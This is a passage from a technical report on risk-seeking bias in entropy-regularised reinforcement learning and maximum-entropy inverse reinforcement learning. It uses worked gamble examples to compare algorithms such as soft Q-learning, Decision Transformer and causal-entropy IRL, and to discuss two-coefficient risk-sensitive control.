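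Soft actor-critic fits Q with the same squared error and adds a network for the policy, because the soft maximum is hard to compute when actions are continuous. Levine describes a version with a third network for V, which learns the average of Q minus the entropy penalty over the policy's own actions. The policy network learns to match exp(βQ), but Q is already an average over next states. Policy-gradient methods with an entropy term also avoid the risk-seeking effect, because they adjust each action's probability in proportion to the return that followed it and never exponentiate that return.

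Algorithms that compute each target from one sampled next state avoid the risk-seeking effect, even if their designer starts from the optimistic backup by mistake. With one sample, (1/β) log exp(βV(s′)) equals V(s′), so the target is the same as under the correct backup, and minimising the squared error fits the mean of V(s′). The effect returns if the network learns the partition function Z instead of its logarithm, because minimising the squared error then fits the mean of exp(βV(s′)).

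Soft Q-learning can still be over-optimistic because its estimates contain errors, and a maximum over several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. TD3, another actor-critic method for continuous control, counters this bias by training two Q networks and using the lower of their values. The bias shrinks as the estimates improve, whereas an algorithm that fails the test stays optimistic even with unlimited data.

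### Reward-weighted regression

In each round of reward-weighted regression, the agent collects runs, gives each run a weight that increases with its return, and fits a new policy to the recorded actions using those weights. Levine describes a family of expectation-maximisation methods that work this way, and notes that some of them exponentiate the return simply to keep the weights positive.

With exponential weights, each round is a sampled version of the repeated conditioning described earlier, so the method converges to the risk-seeking optimum.

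Weights proportional to the return itself do not produce the effect, because an action's average weight then depends only on its average return. If we add 10 to each reward to make them all non-negative, the safe action gives 12 and the gamble gives 2 on average. The probability of gambling then falls from 0.5 to 0.14 after one round and 0.03 after two. Levine mentions an expectation-maximisation method by Toussaint and Storkey (2006) that maximises expected reward.

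The regression step has a separate weakness, which Levine also calls risk-seeking, though of a different kind. Suppose the actions −1 and +1 both earn a high reward and the action 0 earns a low one. If the policy can have only one peak, a weighted fit puts it at 0 because it averages the two good actions. This can happen even when outcomes are deterministic, and with any choice of weights.

Selecting runs by their returns has much the same effect as exponentiating the returns. Suppose an agent flips a coin on each run to decide whether to take the 10/−10 gamble. If it then imitates only the best 5% of its runs, it copies only winning gambles and learns to gamble every time. If it imitates the best 10%, half of those runs are safe, and it learns to gamble half the time.

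### Particle planners

A particle planner uses a model of the environment to simulate many runs, called particles, side by side. After every step, it weights each particle by exp(βr) and resamples, copying particles with large weights and dropping those with small ones. It then takes the first action of one of the surviving particles.

Resampling fails the test because a particle's weight depends on the randomly simulated outcome as well as on the action. With 1,000 particles and β = 1, about 500 take the safe action, 50 gamble and win, and 450 gamble and lose. After resampling, about 997 are copies of winners. The average weight before resampling estimates the shared partition function, so the planner behaves as the exact calculation predicts.

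This planner performs worse with more computation because adding particles makes it gamble more often. With 10 particles, there is a 60% chance that none of them wins the gamble, and the planner then almost always chooses the safe option, so it gambles about 40% of the time. With 100 particles, at least one almost always wins and the planner copies it, so it gambles about 99% of the time.

Adding a learned V(s′) to the reward in the weight does not solve the problem, because V(s′) still depends on which next state the simulation happened to draw. The planner could weight by Q(s,a) instead, or it could draw several next states for each action and average their values before exponentiating. For the gamble, averaging K independent draws gives the certainty equivalent at β/K:

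(1/β) log E[exp(β × mean of K draws)] = (K/β) log E[exp((β/K)R)]

Using K draws divides the transition β by K and leaves the action β unchanged. With ten draws at β = 1, the planner values the gamble at −5.06 instead of 7.70 and chooses it less than once in 1,000 decisions.

### Extreme Q-learning and implicit Q-learning

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. It can't try actions that are missing from the data, so taking the maximum over all actions may pick one whose value is badly estimated. Two methods avoid this by using only recorded actions, with a loss that favours high values.

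Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Q-Learning*, fit a number h to samples x by minimising

E[ exp(β(x − h)) − β(x − h) − 1 ]

Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to h to zero gives E[exp(β(x − h))] = 1, so h = (1/β) log E[exp(βx)]. If the samples x are Q values of recorded actions, h is the soft maximum, with the policy that collected the data as the reference policy. If the samples are the targets r + V(s′) for a single action, h is the optimistic backup.

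*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) uses expectiles. The τ-expectile is the number that minimises the average squared error when samples above it have weight τ and samples below it have weight 1 − τ. It is the mean at τ = ½ and approaches the largest possible value as τ approaches 1.

The table shows the results of fitting these losses directly to the outcomes of the 10/−10 gamble, and of a version where losing gives a reward of −1,000.

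| Loss | Value if losing gives −10 | Value if losing gives −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −8 | −899 |
| Expectile, τ = 0.7 | −5.88 | −792 |
| Expectile, τ = 0.95 | 3.57 | −315 |
| Extreme Q-learning's loss, β = 1 | 7.70 | 7.70 |

Expectiles also give extra weight to lucky outcomes, and for τ above 0.93 the expectile of the original gamble is higher than the safe 2. Unlike values learned with the exponential loss, though, expectiles still depend on how much the gamble can lose.

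Kostrikov and colleagues reject fitting an expectile to the targets because a high target may come from a "lucky" transition rather than a good action. They use two networks instead. One learns V as an expectile of Q over the recorded actions, and the other learns Q by squared error on r + γV(s′), which averages over next states. Garg and colleagues split their method in the same way to avoid what they call "over-optimism about dynamics". *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) also describes Q as a least-squares fit. For implicit Q-learning, the separate value network is still standard in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and in *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026).

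For offline data, both methods then learn a policy by weighting each recorded action by exp(β(Q − V)), where Q is a learned average. Reward-weighted regression is similar but uses the return from a single run instead of Q. With coin-flip data and β = 1, the policy learned with Q almost never takes the 10/−10 gamble. Replacing Q with the return from each run would make it gamble almost every time.

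One version of Extreme Q-learning does fail the test. For deterministic problems, Garg and colleagues drop the separate V and fit Q directly with the exponential loss, as in their modified TD3. They tested this version on simulated robots, whose physics is nearly deterministic, so the experiments could not have revealed the flaw. In an environment with random transitions, it will produce the optimistic backup.

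### Policies that condition on a high return

Decision Transformer is a sequence model that learns from recorded runs to predict each action, given the earlier states and actions and the return-to-go, which is the total reward from that step to the end. It contains no exponentiated reward and no value function. To get good behaviour, the user enters a high return-to-go. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally start with a target above the theoretical maximum, although a target much too high or too low hurts performance.

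Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what such a model learns with unlimited data. If b(a|s) is the policy that collected the data and g is the target return, Bayes' rule gives

π(a|s,g) = b(a|s) P(g|s,a) / P(g|s)

Suppose the data come from coin-flip runs of the 10/−10 gamble. With a target of 10, the model always gambles, because no safe run returned 10. It always plays safe when the target is 2.

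If b is the reference policy, conditioning on optimality gives a weighted average of these return-conditioned policies. The weight on each return g is proportional to P(g|s) exp(βg), so in the gamble, a return of 10 has 99.7% of the weight at β = 1. Setting a high target return has a similar effect to choosing a large β.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this in three random environments:

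- In a one-step gambling task, one action always pays 1 and two others are gambles with negative averages. The data are 100,000 steps of random choices.
- In Connect Four, the opponent neglects the rightmost column 20% of the time. The data are a million steps from a mixture of two players, one of which always plays in that column and so sometimes wins by luck.
- In a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, the agent earns 1 for making a 128 tile and otherwise 0. The data are five million steps from a random player and a trained expert.

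"You Can't Count on Luck" compares Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning, an offline method that learns cautious value estimates, and with ESPER, the fix it proposes. The table gives each method's best average return, where the maximum average is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
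| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gambling result is close to the formula's prediction. One of the gambles gives a reward of 1 half the time and averages −2.5. Among the recorded runs that returned 1, a third took this gamble and two thirds took the safe action, so a model with a target of 1 should average −0.17. The paper's Connect Four results are inconsistent. Decision Transformer never averaged more than 0.2 according to the text, but it averaged 0.8 according to the table. If the table is right, Decision Transformer beat conservative Q-learning, so an algorithm that averages correctly can still lose for other reasons.

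Decision Transformer performed about the same with 5% of the five million frames as with all of them, while ESPER's results moved closer to the target return as the data increased.

Decision Transformer does badly on 2048 because it learns from the random player's lucky wins as well as the expert's skilful ones. Risk-seeking does not explain this result, since every run returns either 1 or 0 and seeking risk would not change which policy is best.

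Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a small example of the same problem. A good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, but the data contain the good action only 10% of the time. Each action accounts for half of the successes, so a model with a target return of 1 chooses each half the time and averages 0.5, instead of the 0.9 it would get from the good action alone. The only other return in the data is 0, so no better target is available. An agent with a shared partition function and the data's action frequencies as its reference policy also approaches equal probabilities as β grows, while the soft Bellman agent approaches always taking the good action.

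They also bound how far the agent's average return can fall short of its target:

shortfall ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

Here H is the number of steps, ε is the largest chance that any step departs from its usual result, and α is the proportion of recorded runs that reach the target. The bound assumes that the agent lowers the target as it collects reward. With no randomness, ε is zero and the agent reaches its target. With even a little randomness, a rarely reached target can mislead the agent, because most of the runs that reached it may have done so by luck. For example, if one action always gives a reward of 0.9 and another gives 1 a tenth of the time, an agent with a target of 1 chooses the second and averages 0.1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues report that these limitations also cause problems in simple navigation tasks and on a standard offline benchmark.

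### Repairs for return conditioning

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this kind of training reliably achieves a target only if conditioning on the target leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. In this report's terms, the tilted transition probabilities must equal the real ones.

ESPER looks for targets with this property. One network sorts the recorded runs into clusters, and a second is trained to predict next states from the cluster labels. The first is trained to make the labels useless for that prediction, so they carry information about the agent's behaviour but not about its luck. ESPER then trains a policy conditioned on the average return of a run's cluster instead of the run's own return. In the 10/−10 gamble, the ideal clusters would be the two actions, with average returns of −8 and 2, so conditioning on the higher return gives the safe action. The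 method depends on a good model of the transitions, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

Return conditioning also cannot combine the best parts of different runs, and later work has often concentrated on this weakness. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses it by setting the target at each step to the highest return that any recorded run achieved from the current state. When transitions are deterministic, that return is evidence of what the agent can achieve. But in the 10/−10 gamble the highest return is 10, so the agent would gamble every time and average −8, although an ordinary target of 2 would have earned 2.

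One of their ways of estimating the highest return is expectile regression on recorded returns. When transitions are random, a high return may reflect luck, which is the drawback Kostrikov and colleagues identified. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method, QDT, which replaces the recorded returns with values from a learned Q-function. This should also reduce the effect of luck, provided the Q-function averages over next states.

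### Language models

When a language model writes a single answer, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each action fully determines the next state, so the optimistic backup and the soft Bellman equation agree, and we can weight whole answers by exponentiated reward without introducing risk-seeking. This holds even if the prompt is random, because the model receives it before answering, as long as each prompt has its own partition function.

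Suppose the reference model gives an answer worth 10 once in a thousand tries and an answer worth 0 otherwise. At β = 1, the reward-weighted distribution raises the probability of the better answer from 0.1% to 96%. The model can achieve this change because it controls every token, but the reward must be a fixed function of the answer. If a grader's scores are random, exponentiating each score favours answers that the grader happened to overrate, as with the noisy rewards discussed earlier.

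Replies from tools and users are different, because the model does not choose them. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the real-world tasks with random transitions. Suppose an agent can either read a manual, which reliably earns 1, or send a guess to a database that returns the right record once in a thousand tries. The right record earns 10 and anything else earns 0. The guess earns 0.01 on average, but its value under a shared partition function at β = 1 is 3.14. With a coin-flip reference policy, the agent guesses 89% of the time, compared with 27% under the soft Bellman equation.

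The same test therefore applies to methods for training language-model agents. Policy-gradient training on full transcripts passes if it uses the returns without exponentiating them. Fine-tuning on only the most successful transcripts and weighting transcripts by exponentiated reward both fail. A planner that scores partial transcripts should take a soft maximum, or log-mean-exp, over the model's own continuations and a plain average over possible replies.

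Developers can leave the tools' replies out of the fine-tuning loss, so that the model learns to predict only its own tokens. The model then does not learn to predict unrealistically good replies, but it still learns to make the guesses that happened to work, because the selected transcripts contain too many of them.

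## What goes wrong when the same model is used to infer a person's rewards?

Up to this point, the rewards were known and the behaviour followed from them. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer instead starts with recordings of someone's behaviour and looks for the rewards that best explain it. This helps when a task, such as driving, is easier to demonstrate than to describe with a reward function.

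The observer needs a model of how rewards lead to behaviour, and a mistake in that model causes errors in the inferred rewards. If the observer assumes that people act as if luck will favour them, someone who doesn't will appear to have unusual preferences.

### The 2008 model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state by a list of features and treat the reward as a weighted sum of them, with weights that the observer must infer. Many sets of weights fit the same behaviour, so the method picks the highest-entropy distribution over trajectories among those whose average feature totals match the demonstrations. When transitions are deterministic, the probability of a trajectory τ is then proportional to exp(R(τ)). Scaling all the weights has the same effect as changing β, so β is 1 below unless stated otherwise.

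For random transitions, the paper begins with an exact construction. Imagine that the environment rolls all its dice in advance, so that every action has one fixed result. The deterministic formula then applies to each set of rolls, with its own partition function, and the model averages over the possible rolls. That average is usually too expensive to compute. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assume that transition randomness has little effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every set of rolls, which leaves

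P(τ) = (1/Z) exp(R(τ)) Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

This is the distribution p\* given by the shared partition function when the reference policy treats all action sequences alike. The paper's algorithm computes it with a backward pass that averages Z over next states, which is the optimistic backup.

The simplifying assumption fails badly for the choice between a safe 2 and the 10/−10 gamble. The sum of exponentiated rewards is about 22,034 if the dice roll is a win and 7.39 if it is a loss, a ratio of about 3,000. The exact construction predicts that the person gambles 10% of the time, because it describes someone who foresees the result and gambles only when about to win. Treating the two sums as equal raises the prediction to 99.7%. Neither prediction fits a person who has to choose before the roll.

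These problems did not affect the paper's own application, which modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a deterministic problem with over 300,000 road segments. The data came from 25 taxi drivers and covered more than 100,000 miles. The model's predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes drivers took, compared with 75.3% for an earlier method, maximum margin planning.

### The risky shortcut

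*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows the problem with an example simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). A walker can take a long route that always reaches the goal in two steps, or a shortcut that leads in one step to the goal or a trap, with equal probability. The goal is worth 1 and the trap −100.

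Suppose the walker collects each reward once, on arrival, and the discount factor is 0.9. The long route is then worth 0.9 and the shortcut averages −49.5. The 2008 model assigns these probabilities:

| Trajectory | Weight | Probability under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Long route, goal | exp(0.9) = 2.46 | 0.644 |
| Shortcut, goal | ½exp(1) = 1.36 | 0.356 |
| Shortcut, trap | ½exp(−100) | about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

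Under the model, a walker with these rewards takes the shortcut 36% of the time and almost never ends up in the trap. The successful shortcut has weight exp(1 − log 2), as if the walker could guarantee the good outcome by giving up log 2, or 0.69, of reward, the usual penalty for an outcome with probability one half. The shortcut is therefore worth 0.31, and would be more likely than the long route if the discount factor were below 0.31. If all the rewards were ten times larger, it would be more likely for any discount factor below 0.93.

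No real policy can produce the probabilities in the table. To reach the goal by the shortcut 36% of the time, a walker would have to take the shortcut 71% of the time, because half of those walks would end in the trap. That would leave 29% for the long route, but the model assigns it 64%. Gleave and Toyer make the general point with a transition that happens with probability ε. Under any policy, a trajectory that includes this transition has a probability of at most ε, but the model's probability for that trajectory approaches 1 as its return grows.

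### What the observer concludes

Suppose the observer watches a walker who always takes the long route. We would expect this from someone who values the goal at 1 and the trap at −100, but the model gave the shortcut a probability of 36%. The observer therefore has to change something to make the model fit.

| What the observer adjusts | True value | Best fit | Predicted probability of the shortcut |
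|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 36% |
| Reward of the trap | −100 | as low as possible | 36% |
| β | 1 | 0.07 | 33% |
| Reward of the goal | 1 | −97.8 | 0.003% |

Assigning the trap a lower reward doesn't improve the fit, because under the model the walker is already likely to avoid it by luck. Lowering β makes the walker look almost indifferent to rewards, and the fit is still poor. The model fits the behaviour only if we infer that the walker hates the goal nearly as much as the trap, and takes the long route to delay reaching the goal.

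To see why the error goes in this direction, write g for the reward of the goal and compare the log-odds of taking the shortcut under the two models:

Soft Bellman equation: ½(g − 100) − 0.9g = −50 − 0.4g

2008 model: log[½exp(g) + ½exp(−100)] − 0.9g ≈ 0.1g − 0.69

The approximation holds as long as the goal is worth much more than the trap. Under the soft Bellman equation, a higher g makes the shortcut less attractive, because the shortcut halves the walker's chance of reaching the goal. Under the 2008 model, a higher g makes the shortcut more attractive, because it reaches the goal sooner and the halved chance subtracts the same 0.69 whatever the goal is worth. Avoiding the shortcut is therefore evidence that the walker likes the goal under the soft Bellman equation, but dislikes it under the 2008 model.

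The 10/−10 gamble shows how large the distortion can be even without discounting. A person who follows the soft Bellman equation with the true rewards gambles about once in 22,000 chances. If the observer fits the 2008 model to that frequency with only the safe reward free, the estimated safe reward is 17.70 instead of 2. The difference of 15.70 equals the over-valuation of the gamble found earlier. If only the prize is free, its estimated value is −5.83 instead of 10.

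These estimates reproduce the person's choices in the original problem, so the observer may not notice the error until the odds change. If the gamble now wins nine times in ten, its average reward is 8 and the person takes it 99.8% of the time, but the model with a prize of −5.83 predicts that they will take it 0.04% of the time.

Fitting a separate reward to each outcome hides the error in another way. Suppose the observer maximises the likelihood of whole trajectories, including their outcomes. The person's few gambles win one time in ten, as the odds imply, and the model can match that rate only if its tilted transition probabilities equal the real ones. Winning and losing must then have the same reward, which is −8 if the safe reward is 2. The fitted model predicts the right choices but implies that the person doesn't care whether the gamble wins.

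### The principle of maximum causal entropy

Ziebart and two of the same colleagues published the remedy two years later. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, start from the fact that a person can't use information that has not arrived yet. They build this into the definition of probability. The causally conditioned probability of a sequence of actions, given a sequence of states, is

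P(a₁…a_T ‖ s₁…s_T) = Πₜ P(aₜ | s₁…sₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁)

Each action depends only on the states up to that moment. The ordinary conditional probability would make each action depend on the whole sequence s₁…s_T, including later states that the action helped cause.

The causal entropy is the average of −log P(a₁…a_T ‖ s₁…s_T). Suppose the walker flips a fair coin to choose a route. The complete sequence of states shows which route the walker took, so the ordinary conditional entropy of the actions given those states is zero. The causal entropy is log 2, which measures how random the choice was when the walker made it.

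The 2010 method then solves this problem:

maximise the causal entropy of the policy π

subject to E_π[Σₜ f(sₜ,aₜ)] = the average feature totals in the demonstrations

where the states follow the real transition probabilities. The standard approach is to attach a weight θ to each feature constraint (a Lagrange multiplier) and maximise

E_π[Σₜ θ·f(sₜ,aₜ)] + causal entropy − θ·(demonstrated totals)

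The last term does not depend on the policy, so dropping it leaves the entropy-regularised objective with an entropy bonus, β = 1 and a reward of θ·f(s,a). The soft Bellman equation with that reward gives the solution.

The multipliers are now the reward weights. This is the same objective that the variational correction gives by holding the transition probabilities fixed, but it doesn't require replacing a likelihood with a lower bound, because the observer models the actions and takes the transitions as given from the start.

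To learn the weights, the observer guesses them, solves the soft Bellman equation, and calculates the feature totals that the resulting policy would produce in the real environment. The observer then raises each weight if the demonstrations contain more of its feature than the policy produces, and lowers it if they contain less. Gleave and Toyer show that this procedure is also maximum likelihood estimation when the reward is linear in the features. With the true rewards, the predicted probability that the walker takes the shortcut falls from 36% to about 10⁻²².

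The 2008 formula goes wrong by so much because it reweights the transitions according to reward, as well as giving a bonus for their entropy. Explanations of the remedy sometimes mention only the bonus. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the model's risk-seeking bias to the transition entropy. This understates the problem, because the bonus alone would add only 0.69 to the shortcut's average of −49.5. A walker who received it and faced the real odds would still take the long route.

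Rawat and Rust also point out that the 2010 model is almost the same as dynamic discrete choice, a model economists use to estimate preferences. In dynamic discrete choice, people's choices look random because they respond to influences the observer can't see. Economists thus have a separate reason for combining a soft maximum over actions with an ordinary average over next states.

The change has weaker experimental support than theoretical support. In one test in the 2010 paper, the method learned to hover a simulated helicopter from five imperfect demonstrations and did better than maximum margin planning. That comparison provides little evidence about the risk-seeking error, because maximum margin planning does not have that error.

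### Later methods and deterministic transitions

Two widely used successors replace the feature weights with neural networks and do not need a model of the environment. According to Gleave and Toyer, both largely assume deterministic transitions.

Guided cost learning estimates the 2008 model's average feature totals from sampled runs, weighting each run by exp(R(τ)) divided by its probability under the sampling policy. When transitions are random, this gives lucky runs more weight. If two runs both take the 10/−10 gamble, the winning run counts exp(20), or about 485 million, times as much as the losing one. The method trains its sampling policy with ordinary entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which averages over outcomes correctly, but weighting the runs this way undoes that averaging.

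Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's state–action pairs from a learning agent's, and extracts the reward from the classifier. It doesn't weight runs by exponentiated return, and its derivation can start from causal entropy, so it need not overestimate the chance of favourable transitions when transitions are random. However, random transitions remove the guarantee that the function it learns is the demonstrator's reward. The method has worked well on simulated robots and some Atari games.

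Some recent papers still use the 2008 formula. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) assumes a demonstrator who maximises reward plus action entropy, then writes the trajectory likelihood as transition probabilities times exponentiated reward, divided by a single Z. In general, this likelihood matches the assumed demonstrator only when transitions are deterministic. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the 2008 framework handles randomness in the environment, but it does so only when that randomness matters little. Other papers use the causal version, including *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which deals with very large populations of interacting agents.

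### People who really do seek or avoid risk

Switching to causal entropy removes the observer's mistaken assumption that people count on luck, but adds the assumption that they care only about averages. Many people don't. A courier who always takes the bridge may dislike risk, care little about early delivery, or believe that the ferry rarely sails. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) gives a similar example from travel research, where an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare or a lack of usable transport.

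Even with the right model and unlimited data, one environment does not settle the rewards. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, describe every reward function that is compatible with a given policy. For any function f of the state, the reward

f(s) + (1/β) log π(a|s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) f(s′)

produces exactly that policy. This ambiguity is separate from the 2008 model's error, and it remains after the error has gone. The transition probabilities appear in the formula, so watching the same person under different odds can narrow it down. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, provided that the person fits the model.

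In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) represent a person's attitude to risk separately from the task. A reward function describes the task, and a utility function describes how much the person values each possible total reward. When transitions are deterministic, the utility function doesn't affect which policies are best, so only choices with uncertain outcomes can reveal it. Observing one environment is again not enough, because two utility functions can explain the same behaviour equally well and still have no optimal policy in common once the transition probabilities change. Observing the person's optimal choices in every possible environment would identify the utility function uniquely.

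They also asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step problem with money as the reward. For 10 of the 15, the choice depended on how much they had already collected. Someone with 1,000 euros in hand might reasonably give up a sure 50 for a chance of 150, but refuse the same bet with nothing in hand. This dependence helps distinguish real attitudes to risk from the artefact. Under exponential utility, money already collected doesn't affect choices, because adding a constant to every return leaves preferences unchanged. The same is true of the undiscounted 2008 model, so no setting of its β could reproduce those ten people's answers. The sample is small and the choices were hypothetical, but an observer can check for this pattern in any recorded behaviour with known rewards.

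Lazzati and Metelli assume that the observer already knows the reward function, and leave learning both functions together as an open problem. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) instead fixes the attitude to risk in advance and infers a distribution of rewards for each state and action, so it can distinguish a steady reward from a variable one with the same average. In the main experiments, the learned policy maximises the average of its worst 5% of returns. If the demonstrator is less cautious than that, the method has to explain the difference through the rewards it infers, as happened with the walker.

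## Can the attitude to risk be set separately from the randomness of actions?

With a shared partition function, a single coefficient, β, controls both how random an agent's actions are and how much it relies on lucky outcomes. The agent therefore can't be decisive and cautious at the same time, as people can. Adding a second coefficient allows the attitude to risk to be set separately from the randomness of actions.

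### One coefficient for actions, another for transitions

Levine's correction amounts to setting the transition β to zero, but other values are possible. Written out in full, the recursion of Rosas and colleagues is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1/βₛ) log Σ P(s′|s,a) exp(βₛV(s′)), summed over next states s′

V(s) = (1/βₐ) log Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(βₐQ(s,a))

where βₐ is the action β and βₛ is the transition β. The action β is positive here, but the transition β can be positive, for an agent that seeks risk, or negative, for one that avoids it.

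Bhole and colleagues reach the same recursion by using separate KL terms for the policy and the transition probabilities. They work with costs instead of rewards, but the weights on their two KL terms are these two coefficients, with the same signs.

Familiar kinds of control correspond to particular pairs of coefficients. The table gives the value of the courier's problem for each.

| Kind of control | Action β | Transition β | Value of the courier's problem |
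|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ∞ | 0 | 2.00 |
| Soft Bellman equation | 1 | 0 | 1.62 |
| Risk-seeking | ∞ | 1 | 3.33 |
| Risk-averse | ∞ | −1 | 1.00 |
| Soft and risk-averse | 1 | −1 | 0.85 |
| Worst-case | ∞ | −∞ | 1.00 |
| Shared partition function | 1 | 1 | 2.73 |

The shared partition function covers every case in which the coefficients are equal. In the worst-case limit, the agent judges an action by the worst next state that could follow, however unlikely. A ferry that sailed on 999 days out of 1,000 would still be worth 0. Rosas and colleagues give a less extreme version that takes the worst case only over a chosen set of transition probabilities.

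In the next table, the action β stays at 1 and only the transition β changes. The agent chooses between the 10/−10 gamble and a guaranteed 2.

| Transition β | Value of the gamble | How often the agent gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.70 | 99.7% of the time |
| 0.1 | −5.06 | about once in 1,200 decisions |
| 0 | −8.00 | about once in 22,000 |
| −0.1 | −9.10 | about once in 66,000 |

An agent with both coefficients at 0.1 also values the gamble at −5.06, but it gambles 33% of the time because its actions are so random. Raising only the action β to 1 leaves that valuation unchanged and nearly eliminates the gambling.

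Bhole and colleagues point out that when the agent keeps adopting its latest policy as its new reference policy, the action β affects only how fast the policy changes, while the transition β determines the final policy. With both at 0.3, the probability of gambling rose from 0.5 towards 1. If we lower the transition β to 0.1 and leave the action β at 0.3, the probability falls to 0.11 after one round and 0.014 after two.

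### Rényi divergence in place of KL divergence

Levine's correction finds the policy whose trajectory distribution p_π is closest to the target p\* in KL divergence. Ito and Kashima keep the real transition probabilities but measure closeness with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α:

D_α(p‖q) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_p[(p/q)^(α−1)]

The order α is a positive number other than 1, and the divergence approaches KL(p‖q) as α approaches 1. An order above 1 gives extra weight to runs that are much more common under p than under q. Runs with a lost gamble are like this, because they are common when the agent gambles and very rare under the target. A high order therefore makes the agent cautious, and an order below 1 makes it seek risk.

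To see the exact effect, set the action β to 1 and substitute p_π and p\*. The transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, which leaves

D_α(p_π‖p\*) = log Z − (1/βₛ) log E_π[exp(βₛ(R − Σₜ log [π(aₜ|sₜ)/π₀(aₜ|sₜ)]))], with βₛ = 1 − α

Minimising the divergence therefore maximises the certainty equivalent of the return minus a log-probability penalty. (Ito and Kashima use costs, so their risk coefficient η is −βₛ.) Since α must be positive, the transition β must be below the action β, which is 1. As the transition β rises towards 1, the best policy approaches the one from exact conditioning. At exactly 1, the objective equals log Z for every policy that gives all actions some probability, so a single policy can be identified only by taking the limit.

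The solution is the two-coefficient recursion with βₐ = 1, and the best policy is proportional to π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)). Taking logarithms gives

Q(s,a) − log [π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)] = V(s)

for every action. A less valuable action has a smaller penalty, and the two differences cancel exactly. The agent's own random choices therefore add no risk to its objective, and only the environment's randomness does.

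The separation is especially clear for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Ito and Kashima show that the average action is then the one that a risk-sensitive controller without regularisation would take. In the earlier example, a controller moves an object by u towards a target at distance x, and noise with variance 1 moves it again. With an entropy bonus, the best policy draws u from a normal distribution with

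mean x/(2 + βₛ) and variance (1 + βₛ)/(βₐ(2 + βₛ))

The action β does not affect the average move. It only scales the spread around it, although the transition β affects the spread too.

Ito and Kashima derive a policy-gradient method and a risk-sensitive soft actor-critic from this objective. The policy-gradient method subtracts the log-probability penalties from the return, multiplies the result by βₛ, and uses the exponential of that product in place of the return. The risk-sensitive soft actor-critic computes its squared error on (exp(βₛQ) − 1)/βₛ instead of Q, so it averages exponentials over next states. As βₛ goes to zero, this expression becomes Q and the algorithm becomes ordinary soft actor-critic.

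The second algorithm was tested on a simulated pendulum. Policies were trained with a pendulum of length 1.0, then run without retraining at lengths 1.25 and 1.5. Performance during training was similar for every coefficient, but the more risk-averse policies lost less performance on the longer pendulums. At a transition β of −0.02, the distribution of costs hardly changed. Ordinary soft actor-critic developed a second cluster of high-cost runs at length 1.5. Risk-seeking made the policies less robust.

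This is weak evidence for the benefits of risk aversion. Ito and Kashima tested only one policy for each coefficient. The standard pendulum task also has no randomness after the starting position, and their theorem implies that the transition β does not change the optimal policy when transitions are deterministic. The differences must therefore come from training or from the networks' approximations. For example, if a policy network can't represent the exact exponential policy, some of the randomness of the agent's actions remains in the objective as risk.

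### Learning the tilted transition probabilities

An agent can also learn an explicit model of the tilted world and train in it. *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco, 2025) does this for both signs of the transition β. The paper's risk parameter is a temperature, so the β values below are its inverse.

They introduce the problem with three actions. Two have the same payments as the courier's bridge and ferry, and the third, a long shot, pays 10 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. The ferry has the highest average, 2, and the agent prefers it when the transition β is between about −0.61 and 0.19. Below that range the agent prefers the bridge, and above it the long shot, whose average is only 1.

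The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It fits a model of the real transition and reward probabilities to stored experience.
2. It fits a second model that shifts those probabilities towards good outcomes if the transition β is positive, or bad ones if it is negative, with a KL charge for departing from the first model.
3. It simulates steps with the second model, starting from states in the stored experience, and trains an actor-critic method on them.

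The second model tilts the rewards as well as the transitions, in proportion to exp(βₛr). The algorithm therefore responds to a gamble the same way whether the modeller describes it with two end states or one random reward.

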